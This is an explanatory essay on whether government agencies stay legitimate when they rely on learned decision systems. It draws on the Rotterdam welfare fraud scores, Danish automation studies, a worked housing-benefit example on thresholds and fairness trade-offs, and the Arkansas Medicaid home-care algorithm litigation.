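# The legitimacy of algorithmic decisions in public administration and the duties of officials who rely on them

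## What administrative legitimacy is and where learned systems enter government

Public administration is the part of government that applies the law to particular people and firms. It grants benefits, assesses taxes, issues permits and investigates fraud. Agencies do this work. The term covers any public body that applies or makes policy under powers the law gives it, such as a national tax authority or a city welfare office. Administrative legitimacy is an agency's entitlement to use those powers. Agencies have relied on computers for decades, but many now also use learned systems, which are programs with decision rules that developers fit to past data instead of writing out. Such a system may score people for risk, sort applications or decide a case outright. Lawyers, philosophers and scholars of administration disagree about how using these systems affects an agency's legitimacy.

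The city of Rotterdam used a learned system from 2017 to help its officials find welfare fraud. The model learned from 12,707 earlier investigations and gave a risk score to each of the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients, according to PS News (2023). Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* describes how each score was based on hundreds of details about the person, from address to hobbies to mental health history. City officials considered the scores when they chose whom to investigate, and on average they picked the 1,000 people with the highest scores, Lighthouse Reports (2023) found. Some of those people had to show bank statements. Others had investigators in their homes, reportedly sifting through laundry and counting toothbrushes. According to Lighthouse Reports, small errors led to benefit cuts, large repayment demands or the loss of benefits altogether.

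The system ranked a recipient named Imane as "high risk," according to the Pulitzer Center. External auditors found that citizens had no way to tell whether the system had flagged them, and that some of its data risked producing biased results. The city paused the system in 2021 after their criticism. If Imane had asked why she was flagged, a caseworker could have told her that her score was high, but that is hardly a reason. The model treated a note that someone showed signs of low self-esteem, for example, as a ground for suspicion, while a caseworker might read it quite differently. Perhaps a data specialist could have explained how the score was produced. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a study of the United States, describes this as a general difficulty. An administrator can trace an odd result from an ordinary database query step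 by step, but the reasoning behind an AI system's suggestion to deny a benefit or open an investigation may be hard to explain or even reproduce.

### How power reaches an official

A caseworker's power over citizens is delegated to her. Voters elect a legislature, the legislature passes a statute that gives an agency limited powers, the head of the agency delegates part of the work to managers, and the managers delegate it to caseworkers. Accountability runs in the opposite direction, from the caseworker up to a minister or mayor whom elected representatives can question. Meijer, Grimmelikhuijsen and Bovens (2021), in the Dutch law journal article *De legitimiteit van het algoritmisch bestuur*, describe this link between politics and administration as a foundation of democratic government because it turns citizens' preferences into official action.

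The chain holds only if the people at each link can see and correct what happens at the next. Software brings in vendors, the companies that build or supply a system, who stand outside the chain. A vendor has to turn statutes, case law and guidance into code, and in doing so may settle points that a manager was supposed to settle. Roehl and Crompvoets (2025), in *Inside Algorithmic Bureaucracy*, studied this in four areas of Danish administration. In 2019 and 2020 they held sixty interviews with managers, specialists and caseworkers, collected internal documents and watched caseworkers at their screens. Managers were only partly aware that they were formally responsible for the automated decisions, and tended to think the IT unit was responsible. The researchers found no official document dividing up the responsibility. One head of department said, "I am struggling with how to achieve effective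 oversight of automated decision-making", and then asked whether managers actually had to. Four policy areas in one country cannot show how common this is, but Denmark is among the world's most experienced digital governments, and there is little reason to expect clearer lines of responsibility in less experienced ones.

Officials use their delegated power to decide individual cases and to make general policy. When they decide a case, they settle what the law means for one person or firm, such as whether an applicant gets a benefit. When they make a general policy, they settle how the agency will treat everyone in some class, such as what evidence of illness it will accept. The safeguards usually differ. Someone whose case an agency decides can expect reasons and a chance to object, while safeguards for general policies emphasize public participation more. In Dutch spatial planning, for example,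 anyone may submit views on a proposal.

A learned system is hard to classify as casework. It scores people one at a time, as a caseworker would, but in Rotterdam the same fitted rule applied to all 30,000 people on welfare, so whoever settled that rule made a choice about all of them. Meijer and colleagues add that if a system keeps learning in use, its rule may drift without any democratic check. This concern does not apply to a model that an agency fits once and then freezes.

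### Coded and learned rules, advice and automation

Some government software uses coded-rule systems, which apply rules that people wrote and learn nothing from data. Roehl and Crompvoets studied Danish municipalities that were introducing one for illness benefits, in an area that produces about 40,000 decisions a year. In principle, anyone who doubts a result can find the rule that produced it and compare that rule with the statute.

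Danish property valuation for tax purposes, an area with about 1.7 million decisions a year, relies on a learned system. The system takes in more than 100 data points about a property and compares it with 15 others nearby. It uses supervised machine learning, in which developers fit a model to examples whose answers they already know. The fitting process determined how much each feature of a house should add to the estimate, without anyone writing those amounts down.

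Agencies also differ in how much of the decision they leave to software. In decision support, an official uses the system's output but formally makes the decision. In the Danish programme that helps people return to work after long illness, the software gathers the data and suggests the next procedural step, and a caseworker handles every case. In full automation, the decision takes effect without any official considering the case. About 70 to 80 per cent of decisions in the other three Danish areas (illness benefits, farm subsidies and property valuation) were made this way. When a case was complicated or data were missing, the system passed it to a caseworker, who did what was needed and sent it back for further processing.

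Any combination is possible:

| | An official formally decides | No official considers the case |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that people wrote | Danish return-to-work programme | Danish illness benefits, routine cases |
| Rule fitted to data | Rotterdam fraud scores | Danish property valuation, routine cases |

Rotterdam's system was therefore decision support, and its officials formally still decided whom to investigate. Full automation can be mundane. Meijer and colleagues cite Dutch student finance and traffic fines as areas where a citizen may deal only with an algorithm.

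### Two meanings of legitimacy

People who argue about whether such systems are legitimate sometimes mean different things by the word. An agency has normative legitimacy if it is entitled to the power it uses, and descriptive legitimacy if the public believes it is. Surveys can establish only the second. Welfare recipients who do not know that a model is scoring them may still trust the office that runs it, but their trust does not make the scoring lawful or fair. An agency can also do everything properly and find that the public still dislikes its use of a model.

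Lawyers mostly use "legitimacy" in its normative sense. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) ties it to the background principles of administrative law, including legality, reasoned decision-making, transparency, participation and review, and holds that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient. Philosophers dispute what normative legitimacy rests on, and *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) doubts that standards made for human government apply to algorithms with the same force. Meijer and colleagues start with a descriptive account of legitimacy as an internalised willingness to obey authority without coercion. But their tests include conformity with the demands of democratic and legal institutions, which an agency can fail regardless of what the public thinks of it.

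### Input, throughput and output

Those tests come from a scheme that researchers in public administration use widely and that grew out of the political scientist Fritz Scharpf's work on the European Union. It divides legitimacy by stage of the decision process. Input legitimacy depends on who had a say, through elections or direct participation. Throughput legitimacy depends on whether the process was fair and open, and whether somebody could check it. Output legitimacy depends on how good the results are for the public. A common shorthand, which *Conceptual framework for increasing legitimacy and trust of sustainability governance* traces to Scharpf and to Vivien Schmidt, is government by the people, with the people and for the people. The same paper warns that authors draw the boundaries differently. It places accountability under input, for instance, whereas Schmidt places it under throughput.

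In *Legitimacy of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer (2022) use the scheme to sort six threats that algorithms pose to government. They had already set out six such threats, two under each heading, in the Dutch article with Bovens.

On the input side, elected representatives may lose control. Ministers and members of parliament often know too little about the technology to ask the politically important questions, so developers end up answering them without noticing that they are political. Trade secrets can make this worse when the system is commercial. The other threat is that citizens have no direct part in the design. A town that redraws its zoning plan has to hear objections, but a welfare office that commissions a scoring model tends to treat this as technical implementation and may never consider consulting anyone.

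The article's first concern under throughput is due process. Technical experts who know little law may translate legal requirements badly, or combine personal data in ways that invade privacy. Some requirements may be too open-ended to translate faithfully into an algorithmic rule. The article's other concern is weak checks and balances. Often neither the official who uses the decision rules nor the bodies that supervise the official can see them, and responsibility can be so dispersed among the user, the developer, those who trained the model and those who keep the data that nobody can be held to account.

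The output threats are more practical. A system may not work well enough to justify its cost. Meijer and colleagues suspect that agencies often follow a trend without a clear business case, and they recommend compulsory cost-benefit analyses and periodic audits. A system may also produce results that nobody wanted, such as biased decisions or the loss of human contact for citizens who need it. To address this, they propose a right to reach a human decision-maker with the power to reconsider the algorithm's decision. They do not think the threats are inevitable. Well-built and validated algorithms could in principle treat people more impartially than officials do, and careful use might in time raise the legitimacy of government.

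The scheme is useful for showing that a system can do well on one count and badly on another, but it does not establish how much of one an agency should give up for the other. The Danish property valuers faced that choice. They had tested more aggressive machine learning methods, which a head of department told Roehl and Crompvoets could have given higher quality. The agency rejected them because it could explain the simpler approach to homeowners. It gave up some output legitimacy for throughput legitimacy. A different agency might reasonably have made the opposite choice, and who ought to make it is a question of input legitimacy.

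### How much of this there is

Official inventories give a rough idea of how widely government uses AI. For 2025, Brookings counted more than 3,600 AI use cases at 41 US federal agencies, five times the number for 2023. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that collects the reports, puts the total at 3,611 from 56 submitting agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The official figures show a rise of 105 per cent from 1,757 in 2024, but Brookings reports a rise of 69 per cent, which implies a 2024 total of over 2,100. The Brookings analyst Valerie Wirtschafter told FedScoop that the increase probably reflected both better reporting and new uses, as well as a jump in NASA's inventory.

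Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that only about half of the entries, 1,818, were in use or in a pilot. Many concern back-office work. Some are much closer to Imane's situation: 17 entries from the Social Security Administration support service delivery and benefits processing, and 170 from the Department of Justice support law enforcement. Agencies have also begun to use language models, which are learned systems that produce text, to help sort public comments on proposed rules, according to *Tracking Uses of AI in the Trump Administration* (2026), a list by the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group.

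Agencies classed 445 of the 2025 entries as "high-impact", meaning that the output serves as the principal basis for an outcome. More than 85 per cent of the high-impact systems already deployed lacked some of the information about safeguards that the budget office requires. The definition is also open to interpretation. Brookings found 32 uses that carried the earlier label for systems affecting rights or safety in 2024 but were not classed as high-impact in 2025. For more than half of these, the agency explained that the output was not the principal basis for a decision. An agency could use the same reasoning to exclude a fraud score that officials merely "consider".

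Canada's first federal AI register, from November 2025, lists over 400 systems at 42 institutions. These include systems that institutions were still exploring, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025). The government promised a second version by the end of 2026 but had not started on it by December 2025, according to its *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*.

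None of these totals measures how many people are affected. An inventory counts a tool that summarises meetings and a tool that decides benefit claims as one entry each, and a single system like the Danish property valuer can be used in more than a million decisions a year.

Anyone judging such a system, whether a legislator, an official or a person with a high score, faces three questions. Does an agency lose some of its right to make decisions when it hands them to a learned system? Should it buy the system as it would any other product, or examine it as it would a new policy? How much must officials understand about the system's assumptions and biases before they may rely on it?

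## The policy choices inside a learned system, worked through an example

The answers to all three questions depend on how much policy a learned system contains. Each value judgement built into its design, such as what to predict or how many errors to tolerate, is an embedded policy choice. These choices are easiest to see in an invented example, which can include facts that a real agency never learns, such as exactly how many of its payments are wrong.

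Suppose an agency pays housing benefit to 10,000 people in a city. It overpays 500 of them, or 5 per cent, but does not know which ones. Most of the 500 made a mistake on a form or reported a change in income late, and a few lied. The agency cannot afford to check everyone, so it asks its data team for a score that ranks recipients by how likely their payments are to be wrong.

### What the score predicts

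The team wants to predict whether a payment is wrong, but the agency's database does not record this. It records which claims investigators marked as overpaid, whom the agency fined for fraud and how much money it recovered. The team could fit the score to any of these, and its choice decides whether the agency looks for mistakes, dishonesty or savings. Each target would produce a different list of suspects. A score fitted to recovered money would flag more people with large benefits, because their errors cost more. A score fitted to fines would partly reflect whom officials had chosen to fine. None of the three would identify people whom the agency pays too little, although those payments are wrong too.

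Researchers call what they care about the construct and the recorded stand-in for it the target variable. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue that some mismatch between the two is almost unavoidable. One of their examples is ImpactPro, an American product that helps choose patients for a programme of extra care. It is supposed to identify medical need, but it predicts healthcare costs. Wang and colleagues explain that costs are often a poor guide to need because access to care is unequal. Someone who rarely gets to see a doctor costs little, however ill she is. An accuracy test would not reveal the problem if it compared the predictions with the same cost records.

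### Whose errors the agency has on record

Suppose the team settles on "an investigator found an overpayment". The model must then learn from past investigations. Of the 10,000 recipients, 2,000 live in the north of the city and 8,000 in the south. The true error rate is 5 per cent in both places, so the agency overpays 100 people in the north and 400 in the south. But it has investigated 40 per cent of northerners and 20 per cent of southerners, choosing at random within each group. If investigators never miss an error, they have found 40 overpayments in the north and 80 in the south.

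Northerners are no more likely to be overpaid than southerners, but the agency checked northerners at twice the rate. Many developers would be tempted to treat everyone without a recorded error as correctly paid. The model would then be trained on an error rate of 2 per cent in the north (40 of 2,000) and 1 per cent in the south (80 of 8,000), and it would rate northerners as twice as risky.

In this example, the team can fix the problem by training the model only on people whom the agency investigated. The rates are then 40 of 800 and 80 of 1,600, both 5 per cent. This works because investigators chose people at random within each group. Real investigators follow tips and hunches, so even the cases they check are a skewed sample.

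*Promises and Pitfalls of Algorithm Use by State Authorities* (Haeri, Hartmann and colleagues, 2022) describes a harder version of this problem in criminal justice. A court that jails a suspect never finds out whether he would have offended if released. To get complete data, it would have to release everybody, which nobody would accept. A benefits agency is better placed because it can check a random sample of recipients, but that costs money and puts many innocent people through an investigation. The agency therefore has to decide how much expense and intrusion it will accept to get better evidence, and it makes that decision by default if it just uses the records it already has.

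### Which facts count against a person

The agency has data on its recipients' income, household size, first language and changes of address, and on whether their forms arrived on time. The team has to decide which of these features the model may use. Late forms may well predict overpayment, but people also send forms late because they are ill or because the agency's letters are confusing. If caseworkers used a written list of grounds for suspicion, somebody would have to defend each item on it, whereas a doubtful feature can easily escape notice in a model with hundreds of them.

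Haeri and colleagues object to features for which nobody can be held responsible, such as ethnicity or family background. They argue that treating people worse on such grounds tells everyone that people of this type deserve less respect. They also object to proxies, features that correlate with membership of a disadvantaged group. Deleting "first language" from the data achieves little if most recipients in the north are immigrants and the model still has their postcodes. But Haeri and colleagues allow an exception for systems meant to offset disadvantage. The current French system for university admissions moves applicants from poorer families up the list, and it could not do so without information about their income.

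Adding features does not always make a model much more accurate. COMPAS, a tool that many American courts use to score defendants' risk of reoffending, had access to 137 features. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Dressel and Farid in which a simple model with two features did about as well.

Developers sometimes make these choices because nobody else will. According to interviews by Haeri and colleagues, the data scientists behind an earlier French admissions system, APB, had to decide themselves how to separate applicants with equal rankings, because politicians did not want to address the question. The system ended up drawing lots. A senior official told the researchers about twins with similar grades who applied for the same course. Only one got in, and applicants did not know there was a lottery. Drawing lots between equals may be fair, but it is a rule about who goes to university,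 and the people who wrote it had no mandate to do so. An agency that buys a finished score from a vendor may not notice that the score depends on such rules.

### Where the threshold lies

The finished model gives every recipient a score. The agency must now set a threshold, the score above which the system flags a case for investigation. The team offers two, and a third row in the table shows what happens if the agency flags nobody:

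| | Overpayments found | Overpayments missed | Correctly paid people flagged | Cases classed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 400 | 100 | 950 | 89.5% |
| High threshold | 250 | 250 | 190 | 95.6% |
| Flag nobody | 0 | 500 | 0 | 95.0% |

With the low threshold, the agency finds 150 more overpayments and flags 760 more people who did nothing wrong, or about five such people for each extra overpayment.

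Whether this is worth it depends on what happens to the people it flags. If they get a letter asking for a recent payslip, five unnecessary letters seem a minor burden. If the agency stops their benefit while it investigates, five families may fall behind on their rent so that it can find one overpayment, perhaps a small one. Missing an overpayment can hurt the recipient too, because the debt keeps growing until somebody notices it.

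The team can't settle the matter with a statistic, because each of the common measures already reflects a view about which mistakes matter. In the last column of the table, the high threshold does better than the low one, but so does flagging nobody. Haeri and colleagues warn that when the cases a system is meant to find are rare, a useless system can classify nearly everyone correctly. Precision, the share of flagged people who really are overpaid, is better at the high threshold, at 57 per cent against 30. The detection rate, the share of overpaid people whom the system flags, is better at the low threshold, at 80 per cent against 50.

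The team could also weight each kind of mistake by how bad it is and add up the totals. The low threshold is then better if missing an overpayment is more than about five times as bad as wrongly flagging somebody. But the team would still have to decide how much worse it is. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, the statistician Chouldechova (2017) reports estimates from criminal justice that missing a reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as wrongly labelling someone high-risk. Using those figures, the benefits agency would choose the high threshold at 2.6 and the low one at 15. Wang and colleagues find no consensus on these relative weights for most uses of such systems.

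Some agencies investigate as many people as their budget allows instead of deciding what score justifies an investigation. Rotterdam's officials, for example, investigated on average the 1,000 people with the highest scores. When such an agency hires more investigators, its threshold falls, and it investigates people it would have left alone the year before, even though their behaviour has not changed.

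### Why two groups cannot get equal treatment in every sense

So far, the true error rate has been the same for everyone. Suppose the agency now extends the system, with the low threshold, to a neighbouring town where the true error rate is 10 per cent, because more people have irregular earnings that they report late. To be fair to both places, the agency wants a flag to mean the same in each, which requires equal precision. It also wants equal error rates, so that correctly paid people run the same risk of a false flag in both places and overpaid people have the same chance of detection.

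Chouldechova showed that an agency cannot have all of this when the base rates differ. The base rate, p, is the share of a group that really is overpaid. For any system that sorts people into flagged and unflagged:

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × detection rate

The formula can be derived by counting cases. Among 1,000 recipients in the city, the agency overpays 50, and at a detection rate of 80 per cent the system finds 40 of them. Its precision is 400 in 1,350, meaning that 400 of every 1,350 flags are correct and 950 are false, or 2.375 false flags for each correct one. The 40 correct flags therefore come with 95 false ones. These fall among the 950 people whom the agency pays correctly, so the false positive rate is 10 per cent.

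Of 1,000 recipients in the town, the agency overpays 100, and the system finds 80 of them. If a flag is to be as likely to be correct as in the city, those 80 correct flags must come with 190 false ones. The false flags fall on the 900 people who were paid correctly, so the false positive rate is about 21 per cent. A correctly paid recipient in the town is therefore twice as likely to be flagged as one in the city.

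The agency can move this inequality elsewhere, but it cannot remove it:

| What the agency keeps equal | What then differs | City | Town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and detection rate | False positive rate | 10% | 21% |
| Detection rate and false positive rate | Precision | 30% | 47% |
| Precision and false positive rate | Detection rate | 80% | 38% |

The only ways out are a system that makes no mistakes or groups with the same base rate.

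Chouldechova's work grew out of a dispute over COMPAS. Journalists at ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk label. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Both were right about the numbers. In the data, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants had reoffended, so if the label was equally reliable for both groups, the error rates had to differ. Chouldechova concludes that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

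An agency can still have good reasons to care more about one measure than another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal rates of missed cases may matter most when a flag leads only to a second look, and equal false positive rates when it leads to detention. By that reasoning, the benefits agency should worry more about the 21 per cent if it stops flagged people's payments than if it sends them a letter.

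*The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) argues that people have made too much of the impossibility, because it rules out only exact equality, which practitioners rarely insist on. The paper shows mathematically, and in experiments on five real datasets, that many models come close to equality on all three measures at once if the agency tolerates small differences. A limit on how many people the agency can select often makes such models easier to find. In the invented town, the formula would allow a detection rate of 75 per cent, a false positive rate of 15 per cent and a precision of 36 per cent, each within about six percentage points of the city's figure. But a correctly paid person in the town would still be 50 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged than one in the city, and somebody has to decide whether that difference is small enough to tolerate.

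Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove a more general result. If the data for two groups differ at all, a system will fail some fairness test however many others it passes, even when the base rates are equal. But the theorem treats any difference between the groups' data as a possible unfairness, and an agency need not agree. If the town has more pensioners than the city, some test will detect that difference, but few people would call it an injustice. An agency therefore cannot prove a system fair by adding tests, and has to explain which differences matter and why.

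### When to retrain

A model fitted to old cases gradually gets worse as rents rise, forms change and the legislature amends the rules. It can also get worse when moved to a new place. Wang and colleagues describe an American pre-trial tool built from 1.5 million cases in 300 jurisdictions. In some places that adopted it, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in the original cases, so the tool's thresholds were far too low and courts detained too many people.

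Retraining on fresh data can make a model's error worse, because the score influences which data the agency gets. The model in the earlier example wrongly rated northerners as twice as risky. The agency has enough staff for 2,400 investigations, so if it follows the model strictly, it checks all 2,000 northerners first and has 400 investigations left for the south. The true error rate is 5 per cent in both regions, so it finds 100 errors in the north and about 20 in the south. If the team again treats everyone it did not investigate as correctly paid, the recorded rates are 5 per cent in the north and 0.25 per cent in the south, and the retrained model rates northerners as twenty times as risky.

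Recipients also change their behaviour. If they learn that late forms raise their score, they will send forms in on time, which the agency would welcome. But if they learn that moving house raises it, some will stop reporting their moves. Wang and colleagues note that such gaming favours those who know how the system works.

The agency also has to decide whether a retrained model is the same policy or a new one. Freezing the model keeps a rule that somebody approved, even as that rule goes out of date. The agency could keep the rule current by retraining every month, but people may then lose their benefits under a version that no manager has looked at. A sensible compromise might be to retrain on a fixed schedule, include a random sample of cases each time and have an official approve the new error rates. The agency would still have to decide how large a change needs fresh approval.

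### The case against predictive optimization

Wang and colleagues think that problems like these count against a whole class of systems, which they call "predictive optimization." These systems use machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual, then use the prediction to make a decision about that person. The invented score fits this definition only partly, because whether a payment is wrong is a fact about the present. But Wang and colleagues say their criticisms apply more strongly the closer a system comes to the definition, and most of them apply here.

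Four of their seven objections have already come up: proxy targets, unrepresentative data, conflicting kinds of fairness, and gaming. Another is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A student may be very likely to drop out because she is moving to another city, and extra tutoring will not keep her. Similarly, the benefits score may correctly flag a woman whose working hours change every week. An investigation recovers this month's overpayment, but there will be another next month. A simpler form might have prevented both, but the agency cannot learn that from a ranking of suspects.

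They also argue that nobody can predict people's lives very accurately. Epic, a large American health technology company, sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis and claimed that it scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A 2021 study measured 0.63. This objection has less force against the invented score, which is meant to detect errors that already exist.

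The last objection concerns appeals. People need an explanation, access to their data and somebody who can correct a mistake. Providing all this properly uses up much of the time and money the system was supposed to save.

To test these objections, Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and chose eight important ones, including COMPAS and ImpactPro. They report concrete or partial evidence for every objection in all eight cases, but its strength varies. For a life insurance product called Velogica, the evidence is partial or circumstantial for all seven objections. Wang and colleagues attribute such gaps to secretive developers and a lack of research, which is plausible, but missing evidence does not confirm that a system is flawed.

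Wang and colleagues mainly argue that developers and agencies should have to show that these tools do no harm, rather than leaving critics to prove harm one system at a time. They offer 27 questions to answer before deployment. They reason that agencies justify such systems by promising accuracy, fairness and efficiency, and that an agency that breaks those promises exceeds the power the public gave it. In the 2023 draft, they called the whole class "presumptively illegitimate". In the abstract of the journal version, Wang and colleagues (2024) write instead that such systems fail on their own terms, but they still place the burden of proof on developers.

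The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues defend prediction by arguing that some decisions need only a forecast. To decide whether to take an umbrella, you need to know whether it will rain, not what causes rain. Wang and colleagues discuss this argument but say they have found no real policy problem like that. Checking a benefit claim comes fairly close, since an investigation cannot change whether last month's payment was right. But it can greatly affect the person under investigation, and the agency has to weigh that too.

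A second reply is that the alternatives also contain policy choices. Johnson and Zhang, also cited by Wang and colleagues, point out that ordinary bureaucratic rules often have vague goals and crude categories, that interest groups get provisions they favour written into them, and that hardly anyone tests the results. A caseworker who decides by instinct also applies a threshold, although nobody can say where it is.

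Wang and colleagues suggest simpler rules, institutional reform and partial lotteries as alternatives. In this example, if the agency picked 1,350 recipients at random, it would find about 68 overpayments, compared with 400 from the same number of investigations at the low threshold. An agency might reasonably reject a lottery for that reason. It could still reserve some of its investigations for random checks, which single nobody out and provide the unbiased data needed for the model.

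### Choosing the outcome beforehand

The political scientists Pascal König and Georg Wenzelburger argue that learned systems create a "legitimacy gap" that better design cannot close. According to Prien's summary in *New article on the legitimacy gap of algorithmic decision-making*, an agency can obtain particular outcomes by changing such a system's parameters in advance. This calls into question the knowledge on which administrative decisions used to be based, and therefore their legitimacy.

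The argument might apply to the benefits agency as follows. Before the agency used scores, caseworkers read and judged each file. They wrongly suspected some people every year, but nobody chose how many. The total came from many separate judgements, and the agency could defend each by pointing to the file and the caseworker's training. Now a manager can see beforehand that one threshold will produce about 950 false positives and another about 190, and she picks one. Her choice determines whether the agency investigates a recipient whose score lies between the two, though the facts in the file are the same either way, and expertise in reading files cannot justify that choice.

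König and Wenzelburger (2021), in *Between technochauvinism and human-centrism*, explain why more data would not help. A learning system needs a "ground truth", a set of known right answers to learn from. Such answers exist for whether a payment was too high, but not for how many honest people the agency may trouble to find one overpayment, because citizens disagree about that and are entitled to. König and Wenzelburger accept that algorithms can help to choose the means to a goal that somebody has already set, but they see democratic politics as the way a society finds out what its goals should be.

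Agencies have long set parameters like these. Tax authorities decide how many returns to audit, and police forces decide how far above the speed limit drivers must go before they fine them. The main change is that an agency using a learned system can estimate the errors in advance and adjust them finely. This could make the agency more accountable if it published the table of thresholds and defended its choice. But a manager who picks a setting in private has the same control without having to answer for it.

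König and Wenzelburger's remedy is to involve the people affected in deciding whether to adopt a system and how to design it, with support from critical journalists and a public that understands algorithms. The public may not care much about being involved. *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement* describes two studies in which more than 3,000 Germans chose between versions of an algorithm for predicting burglaries or skin cancer. They readily gave up transparency and public involvement for small gains in effectiveness. This is evidence about descriptive legitimacy and cannot show that agencies are entitled to leave people out. The researchers measured effectiveness only as the share of true cases that the algorithm finds. On that measure the benefits agency's low threshold is better, at 80 per cent against 50, however many people it wrongly flags.

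### The same choices in a language model

An agency could give the same job to a language model and make most of these choices in the wording of the prompt, the written request that an official gives the model with each claim file. "List every claim that might contain an error" works like a low threshold. "List only claims where two documents contradict each other" works like a high one, but it also changes the target, since a claim can be wrong without any contradiction in the file.

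System instructions are text that the agency or its vendor places before every prompt, and the official may never see them. An instruction to treat missing documents as suspicious functions as a feature of the model.

Other choices come from the model's training. Developers first fit a language model to predict text, then adjust it towards answers that human raters or other models score highly. This adjustment can affect how readily the model flags a suspicion and how it words a doubtful case. The developer usually makes it for general use, without housing benefit in mind. When the vendor switches to a newer model, the same prompt may produce a different list, so the agency's system is in effect retrained at a time the agency did not choose.

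The agency can make its own table of error rates for a prompt by running each wording on a random sample of claims that investigators have already checked, then counting the overpayments found and the people wrongly flagged. Without such a test, an official who changes "might contain" to "probably contains" moves the threshold by an unknown amount.

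## The view that automation gives away the expertise that justifies agencies

An official who moves a threshold by an unknown amount has lost some control over her agency's policy. In *The Automated Administrative State*, Calo and Citron (2021) argue that agencies in this position also weaken their claim to make policy at all. Their argument starts with a problem in American constitutional law. The Constitution gives all legislative powers to Congress, yet federal agencies write binding rules and then enforce them.

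The usual defence of delegating power to agencies is that a few hundred legislators and their staff cannot master railways, disease control and nuclear energy, or keep up as conditions change. An agency can build expertise in one field, respond quickly and adapt its policy to particular cases. The Supreme Court accepted this reasoning in Mistretta v. United States (1989), saying that Congress "simply cannot do its job" unless it can delegate power under broad directives. Courts have deferred to agencies for much the same reason, although in Loper Bright v. Raimondo (2024) the Supreme Court ended deference to agencies on the meaning of unclear statutes.

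Calo and Citron then make the factual claim that agencies are adopting software that their officials do not understand and cannot adjust. Programmers translate the officials' knowledge into code that the officials cannot read. The officials cannot change the rule if conditions change, or give reasons if someone asks for them.

If this view is right, agencies that automate are giving up the qualities that justified their power, and Congress could just as well hire the software company directly. Calo and Citron do not extend this criticism to ordinary outsourcing, because a private contractor may be hard to supervise but can still know the subject, use judgement and explain her decisions.

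### From repairing procedures to questioning the power

Citron had made a different argument in *Technological Due Process* (2008). In American law, due process is the procedure the state must follow before it takes away a person's life, liberty or property, which can include welfare benefits. She found that automated systems were cutting benefits without explanation and without keeping records that would let anyone reconstruct the reasons. Programmers were also changing the law as they translated it into code. Colorado's benefits system applied more than 900 rules that had never gone through public notice and comment. It ended Medicaid coverage for breast cancer patients because of income and asset limits that no law authorised.

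She proposed repairing the procedures by having agencies explain automated decisions, keep records and test their software thoroughly. Testing is expensive, but an agency pays for it once and every later case benefits.

In their 2021 article, Calo and Citron question whether procedural repairs are enough. An agency that sends clear notices, keeps good records and hears every appeal might satisfy due process. But if nobody who works there can tell whether its scoring rule is any good, the agency might still lack the expertise that was supposed to justify its power. Calo and Citron also doubt that agencies should aim only to restore what people had before automation, since better tools might allow the public to expect more.

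### Home care in Arkansas

Their evidence comes mainly from lawsuits, starting with one from Arkansas. Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans with low incomes, pays for aides who help disabled people wash, dress and eat, so that they can live at home instead of in an institution. Before 2016, nurses interviewed recipients, filled in a 286-question survey and used their own judgement to set the weekly hours of care, up to 56 for younger people and 48 for the elderly.

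In January 2016, the Arkansas Department of Human Services began setting recipients' hours of care with an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups, or RUGs. Recipients still answered questions about their health and abilities, but software now used the answers to assign each person to one of 23 groups, and nurses could no longer adjust the hours.

RUGs began as a learned system. Its author, Brant Fries of the University of Michigan, testified that statistical software had searched "thousands of possibilities" for the groups that best explained why some people's care cost more than others'. The result filled 17 pages of code, which a vendor had to translate into its own software. In Arkansas, the rule stayed fixed after that, as in a coded system.

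The new system cut the care hours of 47 per cent of recipients, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016). Ethel Jacobs, a Legal Aid client who was 90, bedridden and fed through a tube, had her hours cut from 46 a week to 35. Davis reported in *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit* that Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, was due to go from 56 to 32. The software recorded an amputee as having no foot problems and reduced his care. Someone with quadriplegia got the same hours whether or not she also had dementia and schizophrenia. The Markup (2020) reported that the vendor had also failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which lowered the hours of hundreds of people.

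According to the University of Michigan's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, Arkansas defended the new assessment as "much more objective" and said the old system had been open to favouritism. It also said many people had gained hours. Recipients replied that the state had no evidence of bias among nurses and could not produce figures on who had gained or lost.

At a three-day federal trial in October 2016, Jacobs's lawyer, Kevin De Liban, asked Fries to work through her case by hand. Fries found that the software had put her in a less severe group than it should have, and the state's lawyer conceded the mistake. Fries accepted that there were probably other undiscovered errors and offered no systematic way to find them. Calo and Citron write that officials admitted they did not know how the system worked, citing an interview with De Liban and the judge's remarks in court.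 De Liban had worked out much of it himself by comparing the code and the assessment handbook with the cases of more than 150 people who had sought his help. The department could presumably have done the same.

### What the Arkansas courts decided

The federal rulings were narrower than Calo and Citron suggest when they say that the judge stopped the department from automating home-care decisions until it could explain them. In *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (July 2016), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas protected Jacobs's hours until the trial but declined to ban the assessment tool. After the trial, the court rejected her claim that the department lacked ascertainable standards, but she won because the department had not properly explained the cut in writing. The ruling covered only her case, although the department promised to fix its notices for everyone. Ledgerwood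 had already won an administrative appeal on the same ground, so relief without a judge was possible, if difficult.

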